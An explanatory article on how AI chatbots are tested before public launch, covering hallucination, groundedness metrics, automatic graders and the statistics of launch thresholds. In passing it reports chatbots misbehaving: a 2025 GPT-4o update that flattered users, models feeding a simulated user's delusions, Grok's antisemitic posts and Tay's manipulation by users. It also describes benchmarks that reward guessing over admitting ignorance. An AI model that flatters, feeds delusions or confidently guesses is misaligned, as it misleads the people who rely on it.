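# Pre-release testing of public AI chatbots: trusted testers, internal red-teaming and quality bars for groundedness

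## The steps between a working chatbot and a public launch

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok) each run on a large language model, a statistical system trained on an enormous amount of text. Pre-release testing happens after a chatbot is running inside the company that develops it and before the public can use it. Employees, hired specialists and invited outsiders take part at different stages, and at each stage someone has to decide whether to give more people access or send the chatbot back for fixes.

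### How a model produces a reply

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this choice as a weighted random draw controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less likely one.

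Training sets those probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of language from a huge body of text. Post-training then trains it to answer questions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem on a ChatGPT update, describes this second stage. The company trains the model on examples of good answers, then has it write its own, rates them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings partly reflect correctness, but neither stage adds a step that checks a finished sentence against the world before the user reads it.

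A model can produce a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. People in the field call this a hallucination, and they also use the word for a statement that nothing the model was given supports. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

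Their explanation has a mathematical half and a social half. For the first, take all the plausible statements on some subject and split them into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Now imagine an easier job than writing: looking at a statement, drawn half the time from the true training data and half the time at random from E, and sorting it as valid or not. Any language model can do this job if one counts as "valid" every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

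err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is how often the model generates an error, err_iiv is how often it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and δ measures how badly calibrated it is, which they argue is small after pretraining. Birthdays show the bound at its worst. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern in the data helps with a date the model never saw. Sorting goes badly, and generation has to go badly too. In a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the data contain no errors at all.

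That is a claim about models before post-training. Hallucination is still avoidable, since a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate. The social half of the argument explains why developers don't get closer to eliminating it. Most benchmarks (public test sets with a score) give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is therefore worth a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance is worth nothing, so a model tuned to do well on such tests will guess. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier work on another pressure from post-training, in which the automatic raters that developers use are imperfect stand-ins for truth, so answers that merely sound right can be rated higher. Both are problems for a company preparing a launch,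 because the scores it collects as evidence of quality may reward the hallucinations it most wants to remove.

### Why every test is a sample

A chatbot that picks tokens at random can give different answers to the same question. Its answers can vary even at temperature zero, which turns that randomness off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

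The texts differ because a server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token scores highest. The researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test, their version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that the small differences accumulate from turn to turn in long conversations. Its appendix notes that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, advises customers to sample an answer several times and compare the results.

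One good reply therefore shows a tester only that a good reply is possible. If the Feynman prompt had been run 100 times instead of 1,000, and the runs were independent, the chance of never seeing the "New York City" version would be 0.992 to the power of 100, or about 45%. Missing it would do no harm, since both versions are true, but testers would be just as likely to miss a made-up drug dose that appeared at the same rate. The public also sees far more replies than any test team can. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and billions of prompts a day. At that volume, a fault that occurs in one reply per million will appear thousands of times a day.

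### The model and the product around it

A public chatbot is a product built around a model. The product also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually out of users' sight), web search, a memory of earlier chats, filters on inputs and outputs, and routing that may send different users to different versions. Developers can get closer to the bare model through an API, a channel meant for other programs. Testing through the API is cheaper and easier, and a lot of published evidence about chatbots comes from there.

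Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini identical prompts through the API and the chat window, covering seven systems and nine test sets. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Repeat runs of the same question also agreed more often through the API (96.9% of the time, against 94.8% in the chat window). The differences varied widely by system and test. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points worse in the chat window on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, while GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better there on a test of social bias. Adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to the API requests barely changed the accuracy gap.

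The researchers acknowledge that they could not confirm that both routes led to the same version of the model. This is a serious weakness, because some of the gap may have nothing to do with the wrapping. But they also switched off memory and, where they could, search, so a product with everything turned on might differ more from its model.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied long conversations instead. They had another language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, ran 14 scenarios of 20 turns each through both the API and the chat window, and graded every reply. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour (flattery, feeding the delusion) through the API as in the chat window. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat window did worse. When they tested the same API endpoint again two months later, its behaviour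 had reversed. The sample is small and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios don't deserve much weight. Still, the two studies together suggest that no fixed correction can turn a model's score into a product's score, so someone has to test the product itself with the settings users will get.

A company has an advantage over outside researchers because it knows which model it is serving. But its chatbot can still fail when the company changes the instructions or code around the model, even if the model stays the same. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI blamed an outdated instruction mistakenly included in the system prompt and said the underlying model was not at fault, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.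 The company said the problem began with a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

A less dramatic case from 2026 is probably more instructive for testers. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three separate product changes caused the drop, and the model's weights and the API were unaffected. One change was a system prompt instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse in combination with other prompt changes. Anthropic added it on 16 April and removed it on 20 April. The company admitted that at first neither its staff's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems users described.

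### The usual order of stages

Companies differ in what they do and what they call it, but most launches pass through some version of the following.

1. Offline evaluation. Engineers run the model on fixed sets of prompts, with no live users, and get scores for things like mathematics, coding and quality of conversation. The scores tell them which candidate version is worth other people's time.
2. Employee testing. Staff use the unreleased product and send back bug reports and impressions, and the team decides what to fix before anyone outside sees it. OpenAI has experienced model designers spend long sessions with each new model, which it calls "vibe checks".
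3. Red-teaming. Specialists from inside and outside the company, sometimes with programs to help them, try to make the system produce harmful or wrong output. They hand over the attacks that worked, and the company retrains the model, adds a filter, accepts the risk or holds the release.
4. Trusted testers. Selected people or organisations outside the company get early access, usually in return for feedback. Their reports help the company judge whether the product is ready for strangers.
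5. Small live trial. A small share of ordinary users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one (an A/B test). The company compares ratings and usage between the two groups, then ships the new version or drops it.
6. Gradual opening. The company lets in successively larger groups and watches what comes back. After each step it can widen access, wait, or restore the previous version, which engineers call a rollback.

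This order is customary, and nobody enforces it. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and risky new kinds of product, and it listed no trusted-tester stage for ordinary ChatGPT updates. It said it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, which is similar to a trusted-tester stage.

The stages still follow this order because early tests are cheap and repeatable, and failures in them hurt nobody. But early tests include only the prompts that somebody thought of. Later stages bring in members of the public, who can reveal problems those prompts missed but can also be harmed by the chatbot's failures.

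### Blocking and tracked evaluations

A testing stage matters to a launch only if a bad result can stop the launch. A blocking evaluation holds up the release if the chatbot fails it. In a tracked evaluation, the company records the result and follows it over time, but no rule ties it to the release decision. The same prompts can serve for either, so an outsider who reads in a system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests) that a company "evaluated" hallucination learns little about whether a poor score would have delayed the release.

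In that same account, OpenAI was unusually open about which evaluations could block a launch. Those dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". The launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, had good offline scores and a favourable A/B test, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. No blocking evaluation had failed, and OpenAI shipped it. Within days, the company was withdrawing the update, which flattered users and validated their doubts and anger.

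OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as formal grounds for stopping a launch, even when the only evidence is a rough proxy or a tester's judgement. This is a bigger commitment than it may look, because a blocking test with no agreed pass mark leaves the decision to the judgement of the people approving the launch, and in April those people had preferred quantitative results.

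### Tay, and the bar Google promised for Bard

Companies had reason to be nervous about launching chatbots publicly well before ChatGPT. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) describes the extensive filtering, user studies with varied groups, and stress tests under a range of conditions that preceded the launch. The company also already ran a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, for some 40 million people in China. Microsoft took Tay offline after a group of users found a weakness and, within 24 hours of the launch, got it to post what the company called "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible words and images".

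Microsoft conceded that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse of Tay but had made "a critical oversight" about this one. It did not say what the weakness was, which limits what others can learn from it. Its stress tests had aimed to make conversation with Tay a positive experience, which was not the goal of the people who exploited it. Microsoft also concluded that no company can foresee every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public, which is an argument for releasing in small steps.

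Tay stayed in people's memories. When Google announced in May 2022 that its language model LaMDA 2 would reach outsiders only through AI Test Kitchen, an invitation-only app, and only after thousands of employees had tried it, Quartz named Tay among the episodes that made such caution understandable. (That was the reporter's reading; the article does not attribute it to Google.)

On 6 February 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2023), announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey*. The chatbot was built on a lightweight version of LaMDA. Trusted testers would get it that day and the public "in the coming weeks". Pichai wrote that Google would combine the testers' feedback with internal testing to make sure Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". Groundedness is roughly the share of a chatbot's factual answers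 that an identifiable source supports.

Pichai's promise left out most of the details of a launch bar, a stated level that a system must reach before release. He gave a rough date for the public release but no figure for any of the three qualities, and he did not say who would judge them or what Google would do if Bard fell short.

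## What groundedness means and how it is measured

Google's researchers published definitions of quality, safety and groundedness a year before the company promised that Bard would meet a high bar for all three. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described the family of models on which Google later built Bard, and scored the models on these qualities. Quality was the average of three ratings: whether a reply made sense, whether it was specific to the conversation, and whether it was interesting. Safety was the share of replies that broke none of a list of rules, measured on conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. The third measure, groundedness, deals with hallucination.

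### Three ratios

The paper has three related measures, each of which is a simple fraction:

groundedness = replies whose claims a source supports / all replies that make claims

informativeness = replies whose claims a source supports / all replies

citation accuracy = replies that give the web address of a source / all replies that make claims, leaving out well-known facts

A "claim" here means a statement about the outside world. "That's a great idea" makes no such claim, so it leaves groundedness unchanged and lowers informativeness. "Rafael Nadal is the winner of Roland Garros 2020" is a claim that a source can support. The third formula's exception for well-known facts covers statements such as "horses have four legs", for which nobody expects a link.

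The name "citation accuracy" is misleading, because the definition only requires a link to be present. In one conversation in the paper's appendix, a user asked how many apples would be left after giving away 18,371 of 184,624. LaMDA answered 6, when the right answer is 166,253, and attached a link to a homework-help site. A link like that would count under the definition as worded.

### What Google did with LaMDA

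For the groundedness test, the team took 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations on many topics, and had the model write the next reply to each. Three crowdworkers then read each reply and judged whether it contained factual claims and, if so, whether they could verify those claims in a known source. The majority judgment became the label.

The team used looser rules when it collected training data for groundedness. If three crowdworkers all believed they knew a claim to be true, the team treated it as common knowledge and nobody looked it up. Claims that the model made about an invented persona, such as having baked three cakes last week, were also exempt from checking. The paper describes the common-knowledge rule only for training data, so the rule may not have affected the test scores. It is still risky, because three people can easily share a misconception and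 the model would then learn that the claim needs no checking.

The largest version of LaMDA scored 73.2% on groundedness, 62.3% on informativeness and 65% on citation accuracy. Before post-training, it scored 57.9% on groundedness and 41.3% on informativeness. Because the formulas for groundedness and informativeness share a numerator, dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made any claim. That share rose from about 71% to about 85%, so LaMDA did not improve its groundedness score by making claims in fewer replies. Roughly 180 of the 784 replies still contained something the raters could not support. With a sample of this size, chance could move the 73.2% groundedness score by about three points either way.

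The team also asked crowdworkers to write replies. LaMDA's replies were more informative than those of people working from memory, but far less informative and grounded than those of people who could use search tools. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers may be a weak baseline, because they had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies, so the gap between LaMDA and a careful researcher was probably larger. However, the groundedness score may have been too harsh, because the team designed the test to be especially difficult, according to Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) in *LaMDA*, Google's blog post about the work.

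### How a more cautious chatbot can score higher

Suppose a company runs two versions of a chatbot on the same 1,000 prompts. The second is more cautious and often replies without making a factual claim.

| | First version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that make claims | 600 | 300 |
| Replies whose claims a source supports | 480 | 285 |
| Replies with unsupported claims | 120 | 15 |
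| Groundedness | 80% | 95% |
| Informativeness | 48% | 28.5% |

The cautious version is clearly better on groundedness alone. It gives 105 fewer replies with unsupported claims, but also 195 fewer replies that tell users something a source supports. That may be worthwhile for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines but not for one that helps with pub quizzes. A chatbot that made only one claim in 1,000 replies would score 100% on groundedness if a source supported that claim. A company that uses groundedness as a launch bar therefore also needs a bar for usefulness.

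### Drafting, searching and rewriting

LaMDA's gains came partly from a procedure that compared a draft with search results before the user saw a response. When a researcher asked the model what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures, the first draft praised them and added that Gascoigne was one of the artists who had inspired Miró. This plausible-sounding claim conflicts with the dates, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

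The model generated a search query, "Miró and Gascoigne", instead of sending the draft to the user. The software passed the query to a search system, a calculator and a translator. The search system returned a snippet from an art gallery's online catalogue saying that Gascoigne had turned to art late in life. When the model repeated the query, the search system returned the second-ranked snippet, which mentioned that she had practised ikebana, Japanese flower arrangement, before taking up sculpture. Given both snippets, the model wrote a new reply that left out Miró, mentioned the flower arranging and linked to the catalogue. The software allowed at most four queries.

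LaMDA learned to do this by imitating crowdworkers, who had gone through conversations, looked up doubtful claims with the same tools and rewritten the replies to match what they found. It still made mistakes. In another conversation, it correctly told a user that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, but a few turns later it said that he had brought back moon rocks.

The claim that Gascoigne had inspired Miró was dropped because the search results contained no evidence for it, although they didn't contradict it either. A true but obscure fact about her would have been dropped in the same way.

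### Supported claims and true claims

Groundedness is different from factual accuracy. Cheng and Thoppilan of Google wrote that grounding does not in itself guarantee accuracy, but lets users judge a reply by the reliability of its source.

A grounded answer is false when its source is wrong. While checking quiz questions for OpenAI, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues found that the History channel's website and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). A chatbot could give either date, link to a reputable page and count as grounded, although at least one of the dates must be wrong. The problem is worse with less reputable pages. Google's AI Overviews, for example, repeated jokes from the web as facts.

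A claim can also be true but ungrounded. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy example in its instructions for an automatic grader. The source text says only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits, and the reply adds that bananas are cheaper than apples. That may be true, but the source does not mention prices, so the correct label is "unsupported".

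Testers measure whether a source supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true, mainly because support is easier to check. A rater can compare a reply with a document without being an expert in the subject, and so can a user who follows the link. Checking whether a claim is true can require open-ended research. For a chatbot that summarises documents, support is also most of what the user asked for. Support is a much weaker substitute for truth when a chatbot answers any question from the open web, because somebody also has to judge the sources.

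### Scoring whole replies or single claims

The LaMDA raters worked with a fairly loose idea of "support". Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) tried to define it more precisely in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, which presents a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources. In the framework's core test, which needs no technical knowledge, the rater is given a source P and a statement s and considers whether it would be correct to say "According to P, s".

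Judging groundedness is difficult because sentences in a conversation can rarely be understood on their own. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the chatbot replies "he was 25 years old". The rater first has to restate this in full as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". Rashkin and colleagues call such a restatement an "explicature", a term from linguistics. If the source gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968, the statement passes, even though his age is not in the source.

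Raters do this in two steps. They first read the conversation and the reply without the source, and decide whether they can understand everything in the reply. They see the source only if they can. The researchers found that hiding the source at first made raters stricter, presumably because people who can see it use it to fill the gaps in a vague reply.

The framework can apply to single sentences or to whole replies. Rashkin and colleagues scored whole outputs in their experiments, and one unsupported detail was enough to fail the whole output. They did this because two sentences that are each supported can mislead when combined, for example if they put events in the wrong order or make "she" refer to the wrong woman.

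Scoring whole replies penalises length. If each claim a chatbot makes has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a reply with 5 claims is fully supported about 90% of the time and a reply with 20 claims only about 67% of the time, although the score per claim is 98% in both cases. A developer can therefore raise a whole-reply score just by making the chatbot's replies shorter. Scoring per claim can hide a serious error, because a reply with 19 harmless true statements and one invented drug dose still gets 95%.

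The whole-reply score seems more relevant to a launch decision, since a user who acts on the invented dose is not helped by the other nineteen statements. Engineers trying to fix the chatbot will probably learn more from the scores for single claims, which show where the errors are. A percentage means little unless it is clear whether it counts whole replies or single claims.

The choice of source can matter even more. Rashkin and colleagues also scored the replies that people had written for Wizard of Wikipedia, the collection from which LaMDA's 784 test turns came. Only 15.6% of the human replies passed, against 92.4% for a model trained to stick to its evidence. The raters compared each reply with one Wikipedia sentence chosen in advance, and people who are chatting naturally add things they know from elsewhere, so a reply could fail even if it was true. LaMDA's raters could use any known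 source. A product team could move its groundedness score by tens of points by switching between these rules, without changing the chatbot.

Even with careful definitions, people disagree about whether a source supports a statement. Pairs of raters in this study gave the same answer about attribution between 88% and 92% of the time, depending on the task. When two of the researchers rated a small sample, they were stricter than the raters. Some disagreements were about names, such as whether a document that only mentions "mayer" supports a statement about John Mayer.

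The ratings also take a long time. Experienced raters needed about 264 seconds to judge one news summary, and the researchers wanted five raters for each, so 1,000 summaries would require about 366 hours of work. A team that wants a fresh score for every candidate version of a chatbot can't wait that long, so developers have turned to automatic graders.

### Automatic graders and their errors

An automatic grader is usually another language model instructed to compare a reply with a source. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) reported that Google's PaLM 2 and some smaller specialised models were more than 90% accurate at detecting whether a passage supported an answer, in all five languages tested. Long replies about long documents have turned out to be much harder to grade.

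FACTS Grounding, a test that Jacovi and colleagues at Google published in January 2025, illustrates this well because they reported how often their graders were wrong. The test has 1,719 prompts. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (the average is about 2,500), a request written by a person, and an instruction to use only the document. The organisers keep 859 of the prompts private so that developers can't tune their models to them. They also removed requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle such requests.

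Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as judges, and each made two decisions about every reply. One was whether the reply addressed the request at all, which guards against the cautious chatbot in the worked example. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded but useless. A reply failed this check only if all three judges rejected it, so the check catches only the worst cases. It lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

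The judges also decided whether the document supported every claim in the reply. A model's score on this measure is the share of replies that a judge accepts, averaged over the three judges. The researchers used judges from three companies because models tend to favour their own output. In this test, models rated their own output 3.23% higher on average.

Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on about 400 replies that people had already labelled. They tried seven versions of the instructions and kept the best one for each judge. Even then, GPT-4o accepted 32% of the ungrounded replies as grounded and rejected 17% of the grounded ones. The figures were 45% and 11% for Claude, and 56% and 5% for Gemini.

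These failures are easy to miss when looking only at overall accuracy. With one of the rejected sets of instructions, GPT-4o accepted 98% of the ungrounded replies, which made it nearly useless for detecting them. It still agreed with the human labels 84% of the time, because most of the replies were grounded. With the instructions the researchers chose, it agreed only 81% of the time. They based their choice on macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on grounded and ungrounded replies and averages the two scores, so that the rarer group counts as much as the common one.

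Newer judges have not solved the problem. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the same prompts, switched to two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and compared them with human ratings of 320 replies. The counts given here are calculated from the published percentages. People rated 252 replies grounded and 68 ungrounded. Gemini accepted 35 of the 68 ungrounded replies and rejected 42 of the grounded ones. GPT-5 was stricter, accepting 22 of the ungrounded replies and rejecting 69 of the grounded ones.

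It is worth working out what such errors do to a score. Let g be the true share of grounded replies. If the two judges made errors at these rates for every model, their average score would be roughly

score = 0.42 + 0.36 × g

A chatbot with perfect grounding would then score about 78%, and a real improvement of ten percentage points would raise its score by less than four. Under the same assumption, no model could score below 42%, but in the published results OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and its o4-mini 29.3%. Either the judges' error rates vary widely between models, or the filter for unhelpful replies removed many of these models' answers. In both cases, a company cannot calculate the true rate from the judges' score.

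Automatic graders can still be useful for comparing two similar versions of the same chatbot, especially if the difference is large. But before a company bases a public promise about groundedness on such a score, people have to label a few hundred replies from the release candidate so that the company knows how well the graders work on that chatbot.

### Testing recall without a source

Many questions to a chatbot come with no document, and the model may answer from what it absorbed in training. Tests of this kind measure factual accuracy rather than groundedness. The best known is SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built from 4,326 short questions with a single answer that should not change over time. One of them is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. (It was Michio Sugeno.)

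Grading is far easier here, since the grader only has to compare a short answer with a reference. When the researchers read 300 graded answers by hand, they disagreed with the automatic grader on two. The questions were a bigger source of error. A third person answered 1,000 of them as a check, and the researchers concluded that about 3% of the test was faulty, mostly because a question was ambiguous, reputable sources contradicted each other or there was more than one right answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later found wrong labels, repeated questions and a lopsided choice of topics in the original test, and produced a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified*.

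SimpleQA's grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third category separates models that decline questions they can't answer from models that guess. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, got 60.8% wrong and declined only 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right, 28.9%, but far fewer wrong, 36.1%, and declined the remaining 35%.

Which of them did better depends on the cost of a wrong answer. SimpleQA's summary figure, the F-score, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It puts GPT-4o slightly ahead, at 38.4 to 35.0. Wei and colleagues also describe a stricter scheme, in which a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer costs p points. A model that is right with probability c should then answer only if

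c − p × (1 − c) > 0, which means c > p / (1 + p)

With a penalty of p = 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with p = 9, when it is more than 90% sure. Setting p = 1 is enough to reverse the ranking, with GPT-4o scoring −22.6 points per 100 questions and Claude −7.2. The penalty directly addresses the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticized, where a guess can win a point but never lose one. The developer must decide how bad a wrong answer is, which is as much a product decision as a technical one.

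The same trade-off appears in newer models. Cheng and colleagues ran a separate test of recall with 2,104 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 30.6% correctly and GPT-5 mini 16.0%, but Gemini also gave roughly four times as many wrong answers, because it declined to answer only about one time in twenty, while GPT-5 mini declined about two thirds of the time.

These figures do not estimate how often the public will get a false answer. SimpleQA includes only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed. Selecting hard questions makes sense for a test meant to distinguish between strong models, but it makes the error rates much higher than they would be for ordinary questions. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short answers also gets its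 facts right in a long reply.

### One model, several factuality scores

The full suite that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025 has four parts, which test replies based on a supplied document, answers from memory, answers found with a search tool, and answers to questions about images. The table shows the results for five of the fifteen models, as percentages.

| Model | Document | Memory | Search | Images | Average |
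|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 41.8 | 49.4 |

Google's models hold the top two places, but this result warrants some caution because Google designed the suite and its models do much of the grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone grades the memory test, Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the search test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 both grade the document test. The suite may also disadvantage Google's models in places, since many of the search questions were chosen because earlier Gemini models got them wrong. Comparisons between models from the same company are more informative.

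Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on the memory test and 73.2% on the search test. The tests use different questions, so search may not account for the whole difference. But a system card that reported only one of these scores as "factuality" would leave a very different impression from a card that reported only the other. A product team also has to know whether its users will have search turned on.

The newer version of a model was not always better. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5 on the document test and also did worse on the other three. Gemini 3 Pro's average was almost seven points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's because of large gains in memory and search, but its score on the document test fell by about five points, more than the margin of error. A company that looked only at the average would have missed this drop, even if its customers mainly used the chatbot to summarise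 documents.

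## Turning a measurement into a launch bar

A groundedness score can stop a launch only if someone has decided beforehand which scores are too low. That takes more than a percentage. For an imaginary chatbot, a complete bar might look like this:

> Engineers pick 4,000 prompts at random from last month's conversations, and the release candidate answers them with search turned on. Three raters check every reply that contains claims. At least 95% of those replies must be fully supported, even at the lower end of the margin of error. The head of safety may waive this rule but must give written reasons.

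Random selection prevents the team from choosing easy prompts, and using recent conversations makes it harder to tune the chatbot to a familiar set. The bar has to apply to whole replies because a score for single claims would usually be much higher. The team names one person who can waive the bar, so that nobody can later claim the decision was collective. The team also has to write all this down before seeing any results, because plans for a launch event can make a score of 93% seem good enough.

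### Google's thresholds

Google doesn't seem to have published a number for Bard's "high bar". Pichai gave none in his announcement. Two days later, after Bard had made a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope in Google's promotional material, a spokesperson repeated the promise almost word for word, again without a number (quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Bungles AI Reveal With Incorrect Webb Telescope Facts*). In an overview of Bard, Google described how the chatbot drafted several replies, checked them against "predetermined safety parameters" and ranked the ones that passed by quality. This process filters individual replies, and a chatbot that wasn't ready for release could use the same process.

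Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, describes internal numerical thresholds that Google products had to reach before release. The threshold was 100% for matters such as child safety. For fairness, Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, reportedly said that it "might be at 80, 85 percent, or something".

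That threshold is rather loose. A product that fails 20% of the time fails a third more often than one that fails 15% of the time, and neither figure means much unless the reader knows what the test was. According to OnMSFT's *Is Google Bard a pathological liar*, another summary of the Bloomberg report, Gennai later overrode her own team's assessment that Bard wasn't ready. In effect, she could waive the bar, whether or not a written rule allowed it.

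### How many replies a bar needs

Any score from a sample has a margin of error. The usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of replies behind it. For LaMDA's groundedness score of 73.2%, using all 784 test replies gives a margin of 3.1 points. But groundedness counts only replies that make claims, of which there were about 667, so the margin is really about 3.4 points. The true figure for conversations of this kind could plausibly have been anywhere from 70% to 77%. If Google had set a bar of 75%, this test could not have settled whether LaMDA met it.

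A bar that ignores the margin of error lets weak candidates through by luck. Suppose the bar is 95%, the test has 500 factual replies, and a chatbot's true rate is 94%. It will score 95% or more about one time in five. If the team builds five such candidates and tests each once, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. The team would then ship a candidate that passed by luck, probably believing it was better than the others.

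Requiring the lower end of the margin to clear 95% mostly solves this problem, but it makes the test much more work. A chatbot with a true rate of 96% would need a little over 3,000 factual replies to have an 80% chance of passing. Having three people check each reply would take about 700 hours of work in total, at the pace of the raters in the attribution study by Rashkin and colleagues.

Comparing two versions takes even more replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 94%, each version needs about

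n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150 replies

This assumes that the versions answer separate samples of prompts. If both answer the same prompts, only the prompts that one version passes and the other fails help to tell them apart. If the versions disagree in this way on 3% of the prompts, about 2,350 prompts would be enough. The reduction in sample size depends on both versions failing on mostly the same prompts, which is more likely after a small change than after a new round of training.

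A difference of one point can be worth this much work because it can affect thousands of answers. If a chatbot gives a million factual answers a day, 50,000 are unsupported at 95% groundedness and 60,000 at 94%.

Rare and serious failures need a different calculation, because the test may not find any. Under the statistical "rule of three", if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that during two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, people made 508 attempts to trick it into giving inappropriate or harmful answers, and its safeguards stopped all of them. By the same rule, up to 0.6% of similar attempts, or about one in 170, could still succeed. A 100% threshold like the one Google reportedly used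 for child safety has the same limitation, because meeting it shows only that no failure occurred in the sample.

### Where the threshold comes from

This arithmetic doesn't help a company decide whether 95% is the right number. The company could aim to match human performance, but that standard depends heavily on which humans it chooses. LaMDA's replies were more informative than crowdworkers' when the crowdworkers had no search tools, but not when they did. Ian Murray, the minister responsible for GOV.UK Chat, called the chatbot "much more accurate than the human context", according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. The Government Digital Service's account of its pilots includes no error rate for call-centre staff, so it doesn't support that comparison. A fair test would put the same questions to trained staff who can consult the guidance.

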